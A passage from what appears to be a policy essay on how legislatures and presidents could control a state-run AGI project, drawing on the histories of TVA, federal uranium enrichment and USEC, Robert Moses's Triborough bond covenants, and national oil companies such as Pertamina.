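The 1959 amendment kept TVA's money out of the budget office's control but left the president the power to choose its directors. In August 2020 President Trump removed the chairman and another director after TVA began replacing its technology workers with contractors. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that he told the board to hire a new chief executive at no more than $500,000 a year and warned every federally appointed board that it could be treated the same way. TVA dropped the outsourcing plan within days. But CKOM noted that Trump had no authority to remove the chief executive, and Jeff Lyash kept the job, with pay far above $500,000, until he retired in 2025.

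Trump went much further in his second term. In *America’s Nuclear Renaissance*, on 20 March 2025, Tennessee's two Republican senators, Hagerty and Blackburn (2025), urged him to "rescue TVA from itself". They wanted the board to stop its search for a chief executive and appoint an interim one "trusted by the president". The board instead promoted TVA's chief operating officer, Don Moul. Within about a week Trump had removed two of the six directors, including the chairman, which left the board one short of the five it needed to make decisions. He removed another director in June.

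TVA kept producing electricity and collecting revenue, but for about nine months its board could not approve new power plants, change rates or adopt the long-term energy plan. The Senate held a hearing in October on four of Trump's nominees (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, 2025), and their arrival around the end of the year restored the quorum. *Blackburn Took Campaign Gifts From TVA Board Nominees While Backing Their Candidacies* (Bose, 2026) reports that all four donated to Blackburn or other Republican politicians while the Senate was considering them.

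In March 2026 Trump returned to the question of pay. The White House's *Promoting Fiscal Responsibility in Compensation Practices at the Tennessee Valley Authority* (2026) told the board to consider, within 90 days, a $500,000 limit for all employees, and to certify through the budget office what it had done. The decision remained the board's, but Trump's appointees now held a majority, as Camacho reported in *Trump asks TVA to cut CEO’s salary by over 90%* (2026). Moul, whose package was worth almost $6 million, announced his departure within weeks. The limit would also have cut the pay of more than 200 other employees, according to Camacho's *Why this TVA chief exec could be more challenging to replace* (2026).

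The board chose Mike Skaggs, who had more than 40 years of industry experience, as interim chief executive and made the appointment permanent on 12 November (Everett, 2026, *Browns Ferry veteran Mike Skaggs named permanent CEO of TVA*). That week, *TVA CEO pay lowest it's ever been as revenue tops $14B* (Dassow, 2026) reported that the chief executive's pay had fallen to a record low in a year of record revenue. Trump had asked for almost the same pay limit in 2020, and the board had not imposed it, although he had appointed most of its directors by then too. TVA did not depend on appropriations in either year. But in 2025 Trump had removed three directors within a few months, which may have made their successors less willing to resist him.

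A low pay limit could especially harm an AGI project, because the project could not offer shares to make up for it. A president who disliked the project's managers could use such a limit to drive them out without dismissing anyone or touching the project's revenue.

Bonneville's staff had even less protection, because they work for the Energy Department. In early 2025 the agency, which had a workforce of about 3,000, lost several hundred current and prospective employees through the administration's resignation offers, dismissals of recent hires and withdrawn job offers. It soon asked some of the dismissed workers to return because it needed them to keep the grid running. The cuts saved taxpayers almost nothing, since Bonneville pays its staff from electricity sales. That revenue had kept the agency open through the shutdown, but it could not prevent the staff cuts.

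Members of Congress have sometimes protected the two agencies from presidents. Reagan's administration wanted to sell Bonneville in the 1980s, and Trump's first-term budgets proposed selling both agencies' transmission lines. Members from the Northwest and the Tennessee Valley opposed the sales, and Congress did not approve them. These members want to keep electricity cheap for their voters, so they have a stronger reason to protect the agencies than to examine them closely. An AGI project with customers worldwide might have no such defenders.

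It has become much harder for Congress to protect a project's directors from dismissal. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot restrict the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, so directors of a new agency with executive power would probably serve at the president's pleasure whatever its charter said. The ruling changed little for TVA, since a federal appeals court had ruled in 1940 that Franklin Roosevelt could dismiss its chairman. But it casts doubt on Senator Sanders's plan, introduced 11 days before the ruling, for a commission whose members the president could remove only for cause. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld such protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, but it cited the central bank's distinct history, which a new AI agency would not share.

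The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could still use quorum rules. If an agency needs a minimum number of directors to act, the Senate can stop it from acting by refusing to confirm the president's nominees. A president can do the same by dismissing directors, as TVA's experience shows. TVA's board may soon lose its quorum again, this time because terms are expiring, a problem WIVK-FM's *TVA Board Faces Potential Quorum Crisis as Two Members Near Departure* (2026) described in November. Trump named four nominees on 3 December, but the board is still likely to lack a quorum in January, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Chattanooga lawyer nominated to TVA board* (2026).

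The effect of a quorum rule depends on what an agency may do without a quorum. TVA's managers could still run the power stations and collect revenue when the board lacked one. Under a similar charter, an AGI project's managers could keep selling and using existing models for months without a working board. A charter could instead require the project to suspend training and new releases until it had a quorum again. The Senate could then stop the most dangerous work by refusing to confirm nominees, but a president could also stop it by dismissing a few directors.

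## Selling uranium enrichment as a state monopoly

In the 1950s TVA's largest customer was another federal business, uranium enrichment, which resembles a state AGI project more closely than a power agency does. The army developed enrichment in secret during the Second World War to make bombs. The government later sold enrichment to civilian customers as a service while keeping the machinery.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors. Enrichment raises that share, usually to 3–5% for reactor fuel and above 90% for weapons.

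### From bomb plants to a paid service

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the army's enrichment plant after the war and built more. At first the law barred anyone else from owning enriched uranium, so power companies had to lease their fuel. The commission estimated that it could have $3 billion to $4 billion tied up in leased fuel by 1980. In 1964 Congress let companies own the fuel, and from 1969 the commission offered "toll enrichment", in which a customer sent in its own uranium, paid a processing fee and got enriched uranium back. Selling access to an AI model works in much the same way, except that the customer sends in text and gets text back.

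The commission charged by the separative work unit, a measure of the effort that enrichment takes, and set a price of $26 a unit in 1967. It was the Western world's only supplier. In 1970 GAO reported that the government's own needs would take less than 15% of the commission's capacity over the coming decade, leaving most of it available to sell.

Congress nevertheless refused to let the commission make a profit. In 1969 President Richard Nixon asked for the plants to be run more like a commercial enterprise, partly so that the government could sell them. The commission proposed charging $28.70, the price it calculated a private company would need to earn its shareholders a 12% return after tax. GAO doubted that this was lawful. Congress settled the matter in 1970 by requiring prices that recovered "the Government's costs over a reasonable period of time".

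The commission also had to submit its contract terms to a congressional committee for 45 days before adopting them, and to refuse foreign uranium meant for American reactors as long as domestic mines needed the protection. The rule on foreign uranium came from an amendment suggested by the chairman of Kerr-McGee, a mining company, so the mining industry had shaped the enrichment business before its first toll sale.

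Sales did not free the enrichment business from Congress's yearly vote on funding. GAO's *Information on Repayment of the Government's Uranium Enrichment Program Costs and Audits* (1984) found that appropriations still funded its operations and investment, with revenue counted against them. Between fiscal 1972 and 1984, the business took in about $12.2 billion and spent about $14.2 billion, including $1.2 billion for military work. Customers therefore paid for about 94% of civilian spending, excluding interest on the government's investment.

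### Contracts that drove buyers away

In 1973 the commission expected American nuclear capacity to reach 1.2 million megawatts by 2000, about twelve times what it turned out to be. It wanted private companies to build the extra enrichment plants. To make demand more predictable, it required customers to sign contracts eight years before they needed fuel and to fix their purchases ten years ahead. It also stopped guaranteeing a maximum price.

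Utilities that would need their first fuel between 1978 and 1982 had to sign contracts by the middle of 1974. Fuel costs little compared with an idle reactor, so they ordered the most they might need. By the end of June the commission had requests covering 257,000 megawatts of reactors, on top of 107,000 already under contract. It declared itself fully booked and stopped taking orders.

Montange (1986), in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery*, argued that this decision forced foreign governments to build their own plants. He was a lawyer who had advised uranium suppliers, and he probably gave the decision too much weight. In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had already agreed to build plants together, through what became Urenco. But the closed order book gave them and Eurodif, a group led by France, a strong argument for expanding.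 The Soviet Union was also selling enrichment to Western utilities.

Then the reactor boom ended. American utilities ordered two reactors in 1978 and none in the years that followed. Many were still bound to buy enrichment they could not use, so they resold the surplus cheaply, and the government had to compete with uranium it had enriched itself. It also owed TVA about $1.2 billion for electricity it had contracted to buy for the enrichment plants but never used.

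This history weakens the case that yearly appropriations guard against bad investments. Congress voted each year on enrichment but not on TVA's reactors, and both programmes overbuilt in the same years on similar forecasts. In 1974 members of the responsible committee complained that the country was building too little enrichment capacity, and in 1976 Congress authorised another plant in Ohio. A yearly vote lets legislators stop a project, but they are unlikely to do so while they believe the managers' forecasts.

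### Losing the market

The American share of the market had fallen to 60% by 1983, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, an analysis for the Congressional Budget Office (Mahrenholz and Quasebarth, 1983). By about 1986 it was 47%. The Energy Department, which had inherited the plants, charged around $140 a unit in 1983, while foreign suppliers charged $100 to $120. The department's marketing director counted 20 contracts lost since 1979, worth more than $5 billion, 18 of them involving European customers.

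The law required the department to recover its costs, so as sales fell it had to spread its fixed costs over fewer units, which pushed up the price and drove away more customers. Even the higher price didn't recover the full cost. GAO calculated that a unit cost $181.79 in 1983, while customers paid $143.90 on average.

The American plants also used an old method, gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Electricity made up about 85% of the cost of enrichment by this method. European suppliers were already using centrifuges, which need about 5% as much power. The department spent roughly $2.7 billion on a centrifuge plant, then abandoned it in 1985 in favor of developing laser enrichment.

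In 1984 the department offered a more flexible contract that capped the price at $135 a unit and let customers buy up to 30% of their needs elsewhere. GAO objected in 1985 that the department had given Congress no meaningful part in the decision. Uranium producers sued, which they could do because their own business was at stake. That September a federal district court declared the contract invalid, putting more than $20 billion of business in doubt. The department appealed and rewrote its rules to fit the contract.

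Competition continued after the price cuts. By 1989 the department charged $117, but officials believed that the Soviet Union was offering American utilities $60 to $65, according to GAO's *Uranium Enrichment* (1989). Urenco charged its own partners $178 and Eurodif charged its partners $193, but both were willing to sell their surplus in the United States for less than $117. Foreign developers whose governments guaranteed them customers at home could undercut a state AGI project in the same way.

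### How much the taxpayers were owed

The business's financial statements for fiscal 1983, which GAO had not audited, showed that it had recovered $12 billion of its costs and had $6 billion left to recover. The unrecovered sum kept growing. GAO put it at $7.5 billion in the mid-1980s and $8.8 billion in *Uranium Enrichment* (1987), and it had reached $9.6 billion by the time of GAO's *Comments on Smith Barney's Uranium Enrichment Analysis*.

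Most of GAO's $7.5 billion figure was interest. GAO started with $1.5 billion of investment from before 1969, added $1.6 billion of later net appropriations, subtracted $1.2 billion for military deliveries, and added $5.6 billion of interest on the government's money. The department had included interest in its prices, but Congress let it spend the proceeds on new plants instead of repaying the Treasury. The utilities, who wanted lower prices, said they owed only about $350 million.

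GAO's method is the better test of whether a business covers its costs, because the government could have used the capital for something else. The gap between the two figures would be much larger for a frontier AI project. If a government gave a project $100 billion and charged no interest, the project could report that its sales covered its costs even though, at a 5% interest rate, taxpayers were forgoing $5 billion a year.

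In 1986 the department proposed to write off about $4 billion of its investment to keep prices down. GAO replied that only Congress could allow this. The write-off would have shifted the loss from the utilities, some of them foreign, to American taxpayers.

### A government corporation, then a private one

The department wanted Congress to turn the business into a federal corporation with flexible prices and freedom from budget restrictions. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 did so, and the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) took over in July 1993, leasing the plants from the department. In 1996 Congress authorised USEC's sale under *42 USC 2297h1*, and ranked the company's survival and a reliable domestic supply above the sale price.

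The government sold USEC's shares in July 1998. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) reported proceeds of nearly $1.9 billion, including $500 million that USEC borrowed and handed over. The Treasury also kept about $1.2 billion of the corporation's cash. Together these sums equaled about a third of the $9.6 billion in unrecovered costs. USEC received some 73 million pounds of uranium and the rights to the laser method, on which the department had spent more than $1.7 billion. USEC stopped developing the lasers within a year.

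The Treasury had tried to protect the domestic supply by making USEC promise to keep both remaining plants open until 2005. But the promise lapsed if the company's credit rating fell below investment grade, which happened in February 2000. Four months later USEC announced it would stop enriching uranium at the Ohio plant. The Energy Department then set aside $630 million, partly to keep that plant ready to restart. Such a promise gives little protection if it ends when the company gets into financial trouble, because that is when the company most wants to close a plant.

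USEC closed its last plant, in Kentucky, in 2013, filed for bankruptcy in March 2014, and emerged that autumn as Centrus Energy. The 2011 Fukushima accident had cut demand for nuclear fuel, and the price of enrichment fell from $155 a unit that year to $34 in 2018, according to E&E News' *Nuclear fuel crisis could foil industry's US revival*. State-owned suppliers survived the same slump. Breakthrough Journal's *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* points out that only the United States had tried to turn enrichment over to private owners.

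The government still needed enrichment for its weapons programme, and the Energy Department says international agreements require it to use American technology for that purpose. The department had supported USEC with uranium transfers in 2012 and 2013, when USEC was the only company using such technology. In 2026 GAO reported that the government expects to spend about $140 billion through 2105 on enriched uranium for national security. So treating enrichment as a business did not spare taxpayers the cost of keeping the capability.

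### Uranium from Russian warheads

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads over 20 years. Russia would dilute it into reactor fuel and expected to earn about $12 billion. The United States planned to resell the fuel and hoped the deal would cost the budget nothing (Arms Control Association's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal*). The U.S. government made USEC its agent for the deal.

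This gave USEC two conflicting jobs. The Russian fuel had already been enriched, so every unit USEC bought replaced one that its own plants could have made. By 2000 Russia supplied about 5.5 million of the 10.5 million units USEC expected to sell in a year, and neither American plant had enough work to run efficiently. The conflict began while the government still owned USEC, because Congress had already told the corporation to operate as a business, and privatisation worsened it. Government Executive (1997) reported that doubts about whether a private owner would keep making unprofitable purchases helped delay the sale.

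USEC's other sales also hurt the deal. It paid Russia for the enrichment and returned an equal quantity of natural uranium, which Russia had to sell on its own. But USEC was also selling natural uranium it had received from the Energy Department, which helped push down the price. Russia halted deliveries three times because it could not sell its share or would not accept the low price. In September 1998 President Boris Yeltsin told President Bill Clinton that he was about to announce the end of the agreement, according to Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security*. The programme was supposed to pay for itself, but the next month Congress had to help save it by appropriating $325 million to buy some of the Russian uranium.

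A year later USEC threatened to resign as agent unless the government paid it $200 million. Its chief executive complained that it should not have to "subsidize national security", according to The Nation's *Insider Enrichment*. GAO found that USEC was still making money on the Russian fuel, but less than it had expected when it went private. The Energy Department refused to pay, and USEC withdrew the threat in December 1999 after deciding that it would lose more by giving up control of the Russian supply.

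The government could not easily judge the demand because it relied on USEC for the figures. The White House committee responsible for overseeing the deal kept no minutes. It also had no plan for replacing USEC, although a presidential order required it to prepare one.

The deal achieved its purpose. By 2013 Russia had delivered fuel made from all 500 tons of uranium, which would have been enough for some 20,000 warheads. The commercial conflict had caused delays and extra public spending, but USEC's need for the fuel also helped preserve the agreement.

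A state AGI project would face a similar conflict if the government asked it to test other companies' models for dangerous abilities. It could protect its own sales by failing a competitor's model, and it would know more about the tests than the officials supervising it. A legislature could avoid this by giving the testing to a separate body with its own appropriation.

### How far the comparison holds

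The American share of the enrichment market fell below half within about 17 years of the first toll sales. Other governments paid for competitors because they wanted a supplier they controlled. High American profits were not the reason, since Congress had forbidden any profit. Governments would have at least as much reason to want their own AI, so a state project could lose foreign customers even if it sold access at cost. It would probably lose them faster if it rationed access, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with enrichment in 1974.

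Enrichment was a single product that hardly changed. A unit was worth the same whoever supplied it, so a seller could compete only on price and reliability, and the American plants were still using a method almost 50 years old when USEC went private. An AI developer can lose its lead in months, but it can also win customers back with a better model, an option no enrichment company had. A state AGI project's income would therefore be less predictable than USEC's, and its managers would have to keep paying for new models just to keep their customers.

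## How Robert Moses used toll bonds against elected officials

A toll bridge earns a much steadier income than a uranium plant or an AI developer. It costs little to run and lasts for generations, and drivers often have no convenient alternative. Robert Moses used toll income to build an organisation that New York's mayors could barely control. He never won an election, but he directed much of the city's public construction from 1934 to 1968.

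Moses worked mainly through public authorities, which are bodies that a legislature creates to build one facility, such as a bridge. An authority sells revenue bonds to pay for construction, collects tolls until it has repaid the bonds, then hands the facility to the government and closes. During the Depression politicians liked the arrangement because the bonds needed no voter approval and did not count towards state or city debt limits, as Owen Gutfreund explains in an essay in Ballon and Jackson's *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (2007).

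New York's legislature created the Triborough Bridge Authority in 1933 to finish a bridge joining Manhattan, the Bronx and Queens. The bridge was to be "self-liquidating", according to the NYC Municipal Archives' *Triborough Bridge*. This meant that tolls would stop once they had covered its cost, but drivers still pay them.

### How a temporary authority became permanent

The bridge opened in July 1936. In 1938 it took in $2.9 million, against yearly debt payments of about $1.8 million. The law required Moses to use the surplus to repay the bonds early, so higher earnings would end his control of the bridge sooner. In 1937 he drafted amendments to the law, and the legislature passed them, apparently without understanding what they did. The fullest account of the amendments is in *The Power Broker* by the journalist Robert Caro (1974), who was highly critical of Moses.

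The amended act still began by limiting the authority's life to five years, plus however long it then took to repay its bonds. But a much later sentence let it issue new bonds to replace old ones, whether or not they were due, and "partly for any other corporate purpose". The authority could therefore keep replacing its bonds before paying them off, and never have to close.

The same sentence weakened the limit on the authority's debt. The legislature had set the limit at $35 million, then raised it to $53 million to pay for a second bridge, the Bronx-Whitestone. But the limit applied only to what the authority owed at any one time, so after repaying $20 million, the authority could borrow another $20 million for something else.

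The authority also had many ways to spend the money. The act let it build roads "connecting with the approaches" to its bridges, and one approach was six miles long and crossed scores of streets. Caro argued that Moses could use this wording to justify a road almost anywhere in the city.

Moses then made these powers hard to repeal. The act let the authority write its toll rates, its rules and anything else affecting the bonds' security into the resolutions under which it sold the bonds. It also made those resolutions part of the authority's contract with the bondholders. Such binding promises are called covenants. The Contract Clause of the US Constitution forbids states to pass laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts". So once investors had bought the bonds, the legislature could not freely take back the powers, even though it had granted them by ordinary law.

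The refinancing also replaced a federal lender with private investors. Some of the new money was to repay the lender $35 million, the New York Herald Tribune reported in *Lehman Signs Bill Unifying Bridge Projects* (1937). The private investors had less interest in what else the authority did as long as it paid them.

### A bridge that could be free in 15 years

Suppose an authority borrows $10 million at 4% interest to build a bridge, and tolls bring in $900,000 a year after running costs. If it puts all of that toward interest and principal, it clears the debt in 15 years. Suppose instead that every five years it borrows enough to bring the debt back to $10 million and spends the new money on other projects.

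| Years after opening | Debt if the authority keeps repaying | Debt if it borrows again | New money raised so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $7.3 million | $10 million | $2.7 million |
| 10 | $4.0 million | $10 million | $5.4 million |
| 15 | None | $10 million | $8.1 million |

After 15 years the city could have had a toll-free bridge. Instead the authority has spent $8.1 million on projects of its own choosing, still owes $10 million and continues to collect tolls. It has never owed more than it did on the first day, so a legislature watching only its total debt would see nothing wrong. The law could force the authority to close only by forbidding it to refinance or by setting a fixed date for handing over the bridge.

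Moses did better than this example because traffic grew every year and he spent some of the borrowed money on new crossings that charged their own tolls. Caro estimated that each dollar of yearly tolls could support about $18 of bonds.

Interest rates also fell. In March 1945 the Triborough Bridge Authority (1945) announced a $110 million bond sale, which it called the largest revenue bond issue ever underwritten. The new bonds paid 2% or 2.25% and replaced older ones paying between 2.75% and 3.25%. Rates were low partly because investors owed no federal income tax on the interest, so federal taxpayers were subsidising an authority they did not control. The authority promised to use the savings to repay the whole issue as early as it could. A year later it merged with the city's Tunnel Authority, and over the next two decades it completed a tunnel and two more large bridges.

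### What the surplus bought

Triborough's yearly income rose from $7 million in 1941 to $70 million in 1967. Moses used some of it to keep a permanent staff of engineers, which the legislature had never let him do with public money. They designed projects before the city had decided what it wanted. When federal money became available, Moses had a finished plan. The city had no comparable staff to prepare another, so a mayor who asked for one risked losing the money.

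In the 15 years after the Second World War, Triborough spent more than $750 million on public works. Together, all the agencies Moses controlled spent about $4.5 billion, while the city government spent less than $3.75 billion. Tolls therefore paid for only about a sixth of what Moses built. Most of the rest was federal and state money that legislatures had appropriated. His independent income mattered more because it helped him control appropriations than because it replaced them. An AGI project that sold model access might likewise use a modest surplus to prepare plans that no other agency could match, and then ask Congress to fund them.

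Moses also used the authority's business to win political support. The authority paid more than $500,000 a year in insurance premiums, which earned brokers over $100,000 in profit for very little work. Caro found that Moses gave the policies to brokers with ties to the city's Democratic leaders. Some of the business went to D. Mallory Stephens, who chaired the state Assembly's Ways and Means Committee and pressed for more in return for his influence.

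The state and city comptrollers had the right to audit the authority, but had never done so thoroughly. By one estimate, a full audit would have taken 50 accountants one year. Legislators would probably have had to approve the money for it, and some of them were benefiting from the insurance. A body that can spend its earnings privately can therefore weaken the legislature's other controls as well as its control of the budget.

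### La Guardia and Roosevelt

Mayor Fiorello La Guardia, who had brought Moses into the city government, learned in 1938 what the covenants contained. A month after assuring the governor that the city kept enough control over Moses's authorities, he quarrelled with Moses over hiring at Triborough, and Moses threatened to take the matter to the bondholders' lawyers. La Guardia replied that bondholders had no say in how the city was run. Moses wrote back, "I think you had better read the agreements and contracts."

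La Guardia's lawyers read the bond contracts and told him Moses was right. The mayor could dismiss Moses as parks commissioner, but to remove him from Triborough before his term ended three years later, he would have to prove wrongdoing. La Guardia also needed the projects Moses was building, and voters liked Moses, so the mayor dropped the matter.

President Franklin Roosevelt, an old enemy of Moses, tried to remove him before the bond covenants existed. In late 1934 the Public Works Administration, which was helping to pay for the Triborough Bridge, targeted Moses by ruling that it would not fund any authority whose members also held city office. Moses made the rule public, the newspapers took his side, and the agency backed down within a few months. Roosevelt lost even though he controlled the money, so Moses's popularity protected him at least as much as his bonds later did.

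In 1939 Moses wanted to build a bridge from Brooklyn to the southern tip of Manhattan, where others wanted a tunnel. The War Department refused permission, arguing that the bridge could block access to the Brooklyn Navy Yard. Friedman (2015), in *Power and Democracy in Urban Planning*, calls this threat "fantastical", and two other bridges already stood between the yard and the sea. But Moses still needed the permit, and he could not get it by making promises to bondholders. The next year the state legislature withdrew Triborough's power to build the bridge. Moses later gained control of the tunnel project through the merger with the Tunnel Authority.

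A government could use permits in the same way to restrain an AGI project that no longer needed public money. If the project needed a licence for each large training run, the regulator could block a run regardless of the project's revenue. But permits give officials control only if the people who grant them are not the project's allies.

### How the governor got the tolls

By the mid-1960s the city's subways badly needed money, and Triborough had a surplus. In 1966 Mayor John Lindsay proposed combining Triborough with the agency that ran the subways, but the state legislature rejected his bill. In 1967 Governor Nelson Rockefeller signed a law placing Triborough under what became the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA). He had already taken away Moses's state posts by accepting a resignation that Moses had offered as a bluff.

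Moses agreed to the merger and campaigned for the $2.5 billion transport bond issue that went with it, but he lost his post when the law took effect in March 1968. The Village Voice's *New York's Master Builders* reported that he received a $35,000-a-year consultancy. It also cited another newspaper's report that Rockefeller had promised him a new bridge across Long Island Sound, but the bridge was never built.

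The bondholders could still have stopped the merger, and Caro believed that a lawsuit could well have succeeded. Their trustee, which enforced the covenants for all of them, was Chase Manhattan Bank, and its president was the governor's brother, David. In February 1968 the bondholders accepted the merger and the challenge was dropped. Caro concluded that Moses could be removed only because the governor's brother happened to run the trustee bank.

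Friedman gives more weight to the Rockefellers' property interests, which by then conflicted with Moses's road-building. On either account, Moses had relied on a legal right that belonged to his lenders. They could enforce the covenants or trade them away, and they had little reason to fight for his job as long as they expected to be repaid. A legislature facing an entrenched AGI project might therefore do better to negotiate with its lenders than with its managers.

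Triborough has since contributed more than $10 billion to buses, subways and commuter trains. A New York court later described subsidising transit as the "express purpose" of the merger. But the money went to an authority dominated by the governor's appointees, so the governor gained much more control over it than New York City's elected officials did.

### What the Supreme Court made of covenants

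Because Rockefeller settled, no court decided how far Triborough's covenants bound the state. A dispute over the Port Authority, a separate body run jointly by New York and New Jersey, soon resolved much of that question.

In 1962 New York and New Jersey wanted the Port Authority to take over a failing commuter railway. The authority's bondholders feared that railway losses would consume the tolls that secured their bonds, so the states promised that the authority would not take on further loss-making passenger railways if its rail deficits exceeded a tenth of its general reserve fund. By 1973 that limit was about $17 million, and the existing railway was losing $24.9 million. In 1974, during the oil crisis, both states repealed the promise so they could spend tolls on public transport.

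In *United States Trust Company of New York v. New Jersey* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the repeal by four votes to three. It held that a state may break its own financial promise only if doing so is "reasonable and necessary to serve an important public purpose". The Court would not simply defer to the legislatures on this, because a state benefits from cancelling its own debts. It found the repeal unnecessary because the states could have weakened the promise instead of abolishing it, or taxed petrol and parking to pay for trains. It also found the repeal unreasonable because the need for public transport was well known in 1962.

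The ruling nevertheless left the states several ways out of the promise. They could buy out the bondholders' rights for fair compensation, or seek the consent of those holding 60% of the bonds. They could also leave the promise out of future bonds, as they had done in 1973. And a state could not bind itself never to close a facility "for health or safety reasons". Caro's claim that nobody could ever revoke Moses's powers without his consent was therefore too strong. If a state AI authority promised its bondholders that it would keep a certain model on sale, the state could probably still withdraw the model because it was dangerous, but it would have much more trouble diverting the revenue to schools.

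New York later tried to control its authorities before they borrowed. After the state's Urban Development Corporation defaulted in 1975, the legislature created a Public Authorities Control Board, which must approve new borrowing by several large authorities. Representatives of the governor and the leaders of both legislative chambers must all agree. In 2005 the legislative leaders used this veto to block a football stadium in Manhattan. Laws passed in 2005 and 2009 required more disclosure, set up an office to monitor authorities, and let the state comptroller review many large contracts awarded without competition. These laws address the secrecy that Moses exploited, but the control board does more to restore the legislature's power because it acts before bondholders acquire any rights.

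### The dispute over Moses's record

Caro blamed Moses for much of New York's decline and estimated that his projects had displaced more than 250,000 people. In the 2007 book he edited with Hilary Ballon, the historian Kenneth Jackson argues that the city could not have recovered after the 1970s without the roads, bridges and housing Moses built. He points out that other American cities cleared neighbourhoods and built highways without a Moses, and that New York stayed less dependent on cars than any of them. Moses also opened the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge three months early and under budget. He did not get rich from the insurance business, and left an estate of only $50,000.

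An article in City Journal, a magazine published by a free-market research institute, denies that Moses escaped democratic control at all. A private planning group had proposed many of his highways in 1929. The city's Board of Estimate, made up of its main elected officials, had to approve land purchases, and it refused to approve his expressway across midtown Manhattan. The article also argues that the state and city intended surplus tolls to be spent on more crossings.

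The board's votes show that Moses was not a dictator, but the board did not always choose freely. In the Bronx, he built both ends of an expressway before the board approved the land for the middle, where about 1,400 families lived, so a refusal would have left the city with two disconnected roads.

The revisionists are more convincing about what Moses built than about what he prevented. For most of his career, elected officials wanted highways too, and Gutfreund found little evidence that anyone was effectively promoting public transport instead. But when a mayor wanted to spend toll revenue on the subways, he could not get it. The bonds gave Moses more power to stop elected officials from spending the tolls on other things than to impose projects on them.

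### Long bonds for short-lived machines

An AI authority could copy Moses's legal clauses more easily than it could acquire assets as durable as his bridges. The Henry Hudson Bridge needed painting only once every four years, at a cost of $18,000, so investors could be confident it would still earn tolls in 40 years. AI chips lose their value much faster, and large technology companies have generally written off their servers over about five or six years.

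Suppose an authority borrows $10 billion at 5% to buy chips that last five years. With a 30-year bond, it would pay about $650 million a year and still owe $9.2 billion when the chips wore out. If it financed replacements the same way every five years, after ten years it would owe about $27 billion and own $10 billion of working chips. Lenders would probably insist on five-year bonds instead, which would raise the annual payment to $2.3 billion, about three and a half times as much.

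Buildings and power equipment can support longer loans. In October 2025 investors bought about $27 billion of bonds, running until 2049, to pay for buildings and long-lived equipment, such as power and cooling systems, at a data centre for Meta in Louisiana. Meta backed the deal by guaranteeing the property's value. An AI authority could offer something similar if it had a customer as financially strong as Meta. The government is the obvious candidate, but then taxpayers would be backing the bonds, and the authority would not really be financing itself.

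Without such a guarantee, investors would be relying on future sales of model access. Triborough could promise its investors that nobody would build a competing bridge nearby, but an AI authority could not make the same promise about better models.

Shorter bonds would give a legislature a better chance of regaining control. If it stopped the authority from putting a promise into new bonds, the last old bonds containing that promise would mature within five years instead of 40. But if the legislature did nothing, Moses's method would still work with short bonds, because the authority could sell new ones every year and always have some outstanding.

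### Whether Congress would be bound

The Contract Clause applies only to states, so it would not protect a federal AI project's bond covenants, just as it does not protect TVA's. If New York or California created an AI authority, the clause would protect its covenants as it did the Port Authority's.

However, Congress is not entirely free to break its promises. In the 1977 case, the Supreme Court cited two earlier rulings. *Lynch v. United States* (1934) held that needing money does not excuse the government from its contracts, and *Perry v. United States* (1935) held that Congress may not repudiate its own debts. But the bondholder in *Perry* received nothing because he could not show that he had lost money. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Court held the government liable for damages after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised to savings banks.

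A federal covenant with lenders would probably not prevent Congress from changing an AGI project's charter, but it could make the change expensive. When the government breaks such a covenant, courts usually award money instead of ordering it to comply, and a permanent appropriation pays most judgments against the United States. Taxpayers could therefore compensate the project's lenders without any new vote in Congress.

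A safety law covering every AI developer would carry less risk of damages, even if it cut the project's income, because the government is generally not liable as a contractor for laws that serve the general public. A law aimed only at the project's revenue would be easier to challenge. Congress could reduce the risk of damages by stating in the original charter, and in every bond, that it may change the project's powers without compensation. Investors would demand higher interest on these bonds, and the project's managers would probably argue that nobody would buy them.

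## National oil companies that grew beyond their governments' control

A national oil company, which a government owns or controls, may handle much of a country's public income. *Massive and Misunderstood* (Heller and Mihalyi, 2019), a study of 71 of these companies for the Natural Resource Governance Institute, a research and advocacy group, found that in at least 25 countries the company's revenue equalled 20% or more of all government revenue. Critics have called several of these companies a "state within a state" because they spend public money on the scale of a government but mostly outside the budget.

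### How a company gets ahead of its ministry

A national oil company usually receives oil revenue before the treasury does. It sells its own oil, and often the state's share of oil that private producers pump, then subtracts its costs and sends some of the rest to the treasury. A finance minister who thinks the payment is too small has to recover money that the company may already have spent.

The minister also needs to know what the oil should have cost to produce. Suppose a company sells oil for $10 billion, reports costs of $6 billion and pays the treasury the remaining $4 billion. If it could have produced the oil for $5 billion, the treasury has lost $1 billion. To prove this, the ministry would need engineers who know what a well should cost, but most of the country's best engineers work for the company, which pays them better.

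Borrowing abroad lets a national oil company spend more than it earns. Foreign banks lend to it because it has oil to sell and because they expect the government to rescue it. If the company borrows in its own name, the legislature may not learn how much the company owes until it cannot pay. Chad's national oil company disclosed a large debt only when it needed help from donors, according to Heller and Mihalyi. In NRGI's *National Oil Company Database* (2022), 15 companies had long-term liabilities in 2020 that exceeded 5% of their country's GDP.

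### Pertamina's $10 billion debt

Indonesia's Pertamina had all of these advantages under Ibnu Sutowo, an army general who ran the company and its predecessor from 1957 to 1976. Foreign companies produced most of the country's oil and paid much of what they owed the state through Pertamina. Ibnu used its income and credit to expand into steel, fertiliser, tankers, hotels and rice farming. He also paid for things that the army and President Suharto wanted but the budget did not cover, which gave them a reason to protect him.

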